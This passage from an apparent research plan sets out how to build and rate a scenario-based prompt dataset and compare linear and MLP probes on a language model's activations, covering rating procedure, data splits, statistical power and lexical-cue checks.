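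At least five people rate the severity of each prompt on a five-point scale without seeing the intended label. If most of them disagree with that label, the writers revise or drop the whole scenario, since removing single prompts would unbalance the dataset. Prompts with split votes get ten more ratings. The first round alone requires 32,000 ratings for 6,400 prompts, so a team with a small budget could rate all the test prompts and only a sample of the others.

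The researchers put 260 scenarios in the training set, 40 in the validation set and 100 in the test set, keeping all 16 versions of a scenario in the same set. If the difference between the probes' results has a correlation of 0.1 between versions of the same scenario, the 1,600 test prompts are equivalent to about 640 independent ones. With the disagreement rate assumed earlier, that is enough to detect the difference between a linear probe with 80% accuracy and an MLP that makes a fifth fewer errors.

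Before training any probes on activations, the researchers run classifiers on single words, word pairs and short character sequences. The single-word classifier should score close to 0.5 on new scenarios. If it scores 0.7, the writers have probably left a cue in the text.

A reasonable target is for the linear probe to score between 75% and 90% on a dataset where the ratings imply a ceiling of at least 95%. At 90%, detecting the same proportional improvement would require about twice as many test scenarios. The team should run a pilot on separate scenarios to check that the probe's accuracy falls within the target range. If it scores 98%, they can write subtler scenarios for the real test, but they should not delete the pilot scenarios it gets right and reuse the rest.

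If the linear probe scores close to 50%, the researchers can fit a separate linear probe to each of the two aims. If both probes do well on new scenarios, that layer probably holds the aim and the object separately, without a linear signal for their combination. An MLP with enough training data should then have a clear advantage. The researchers should repeat the comparison at every layer, since a linear probe may be able to read the combination deeper in the model, as in the queue experiment.
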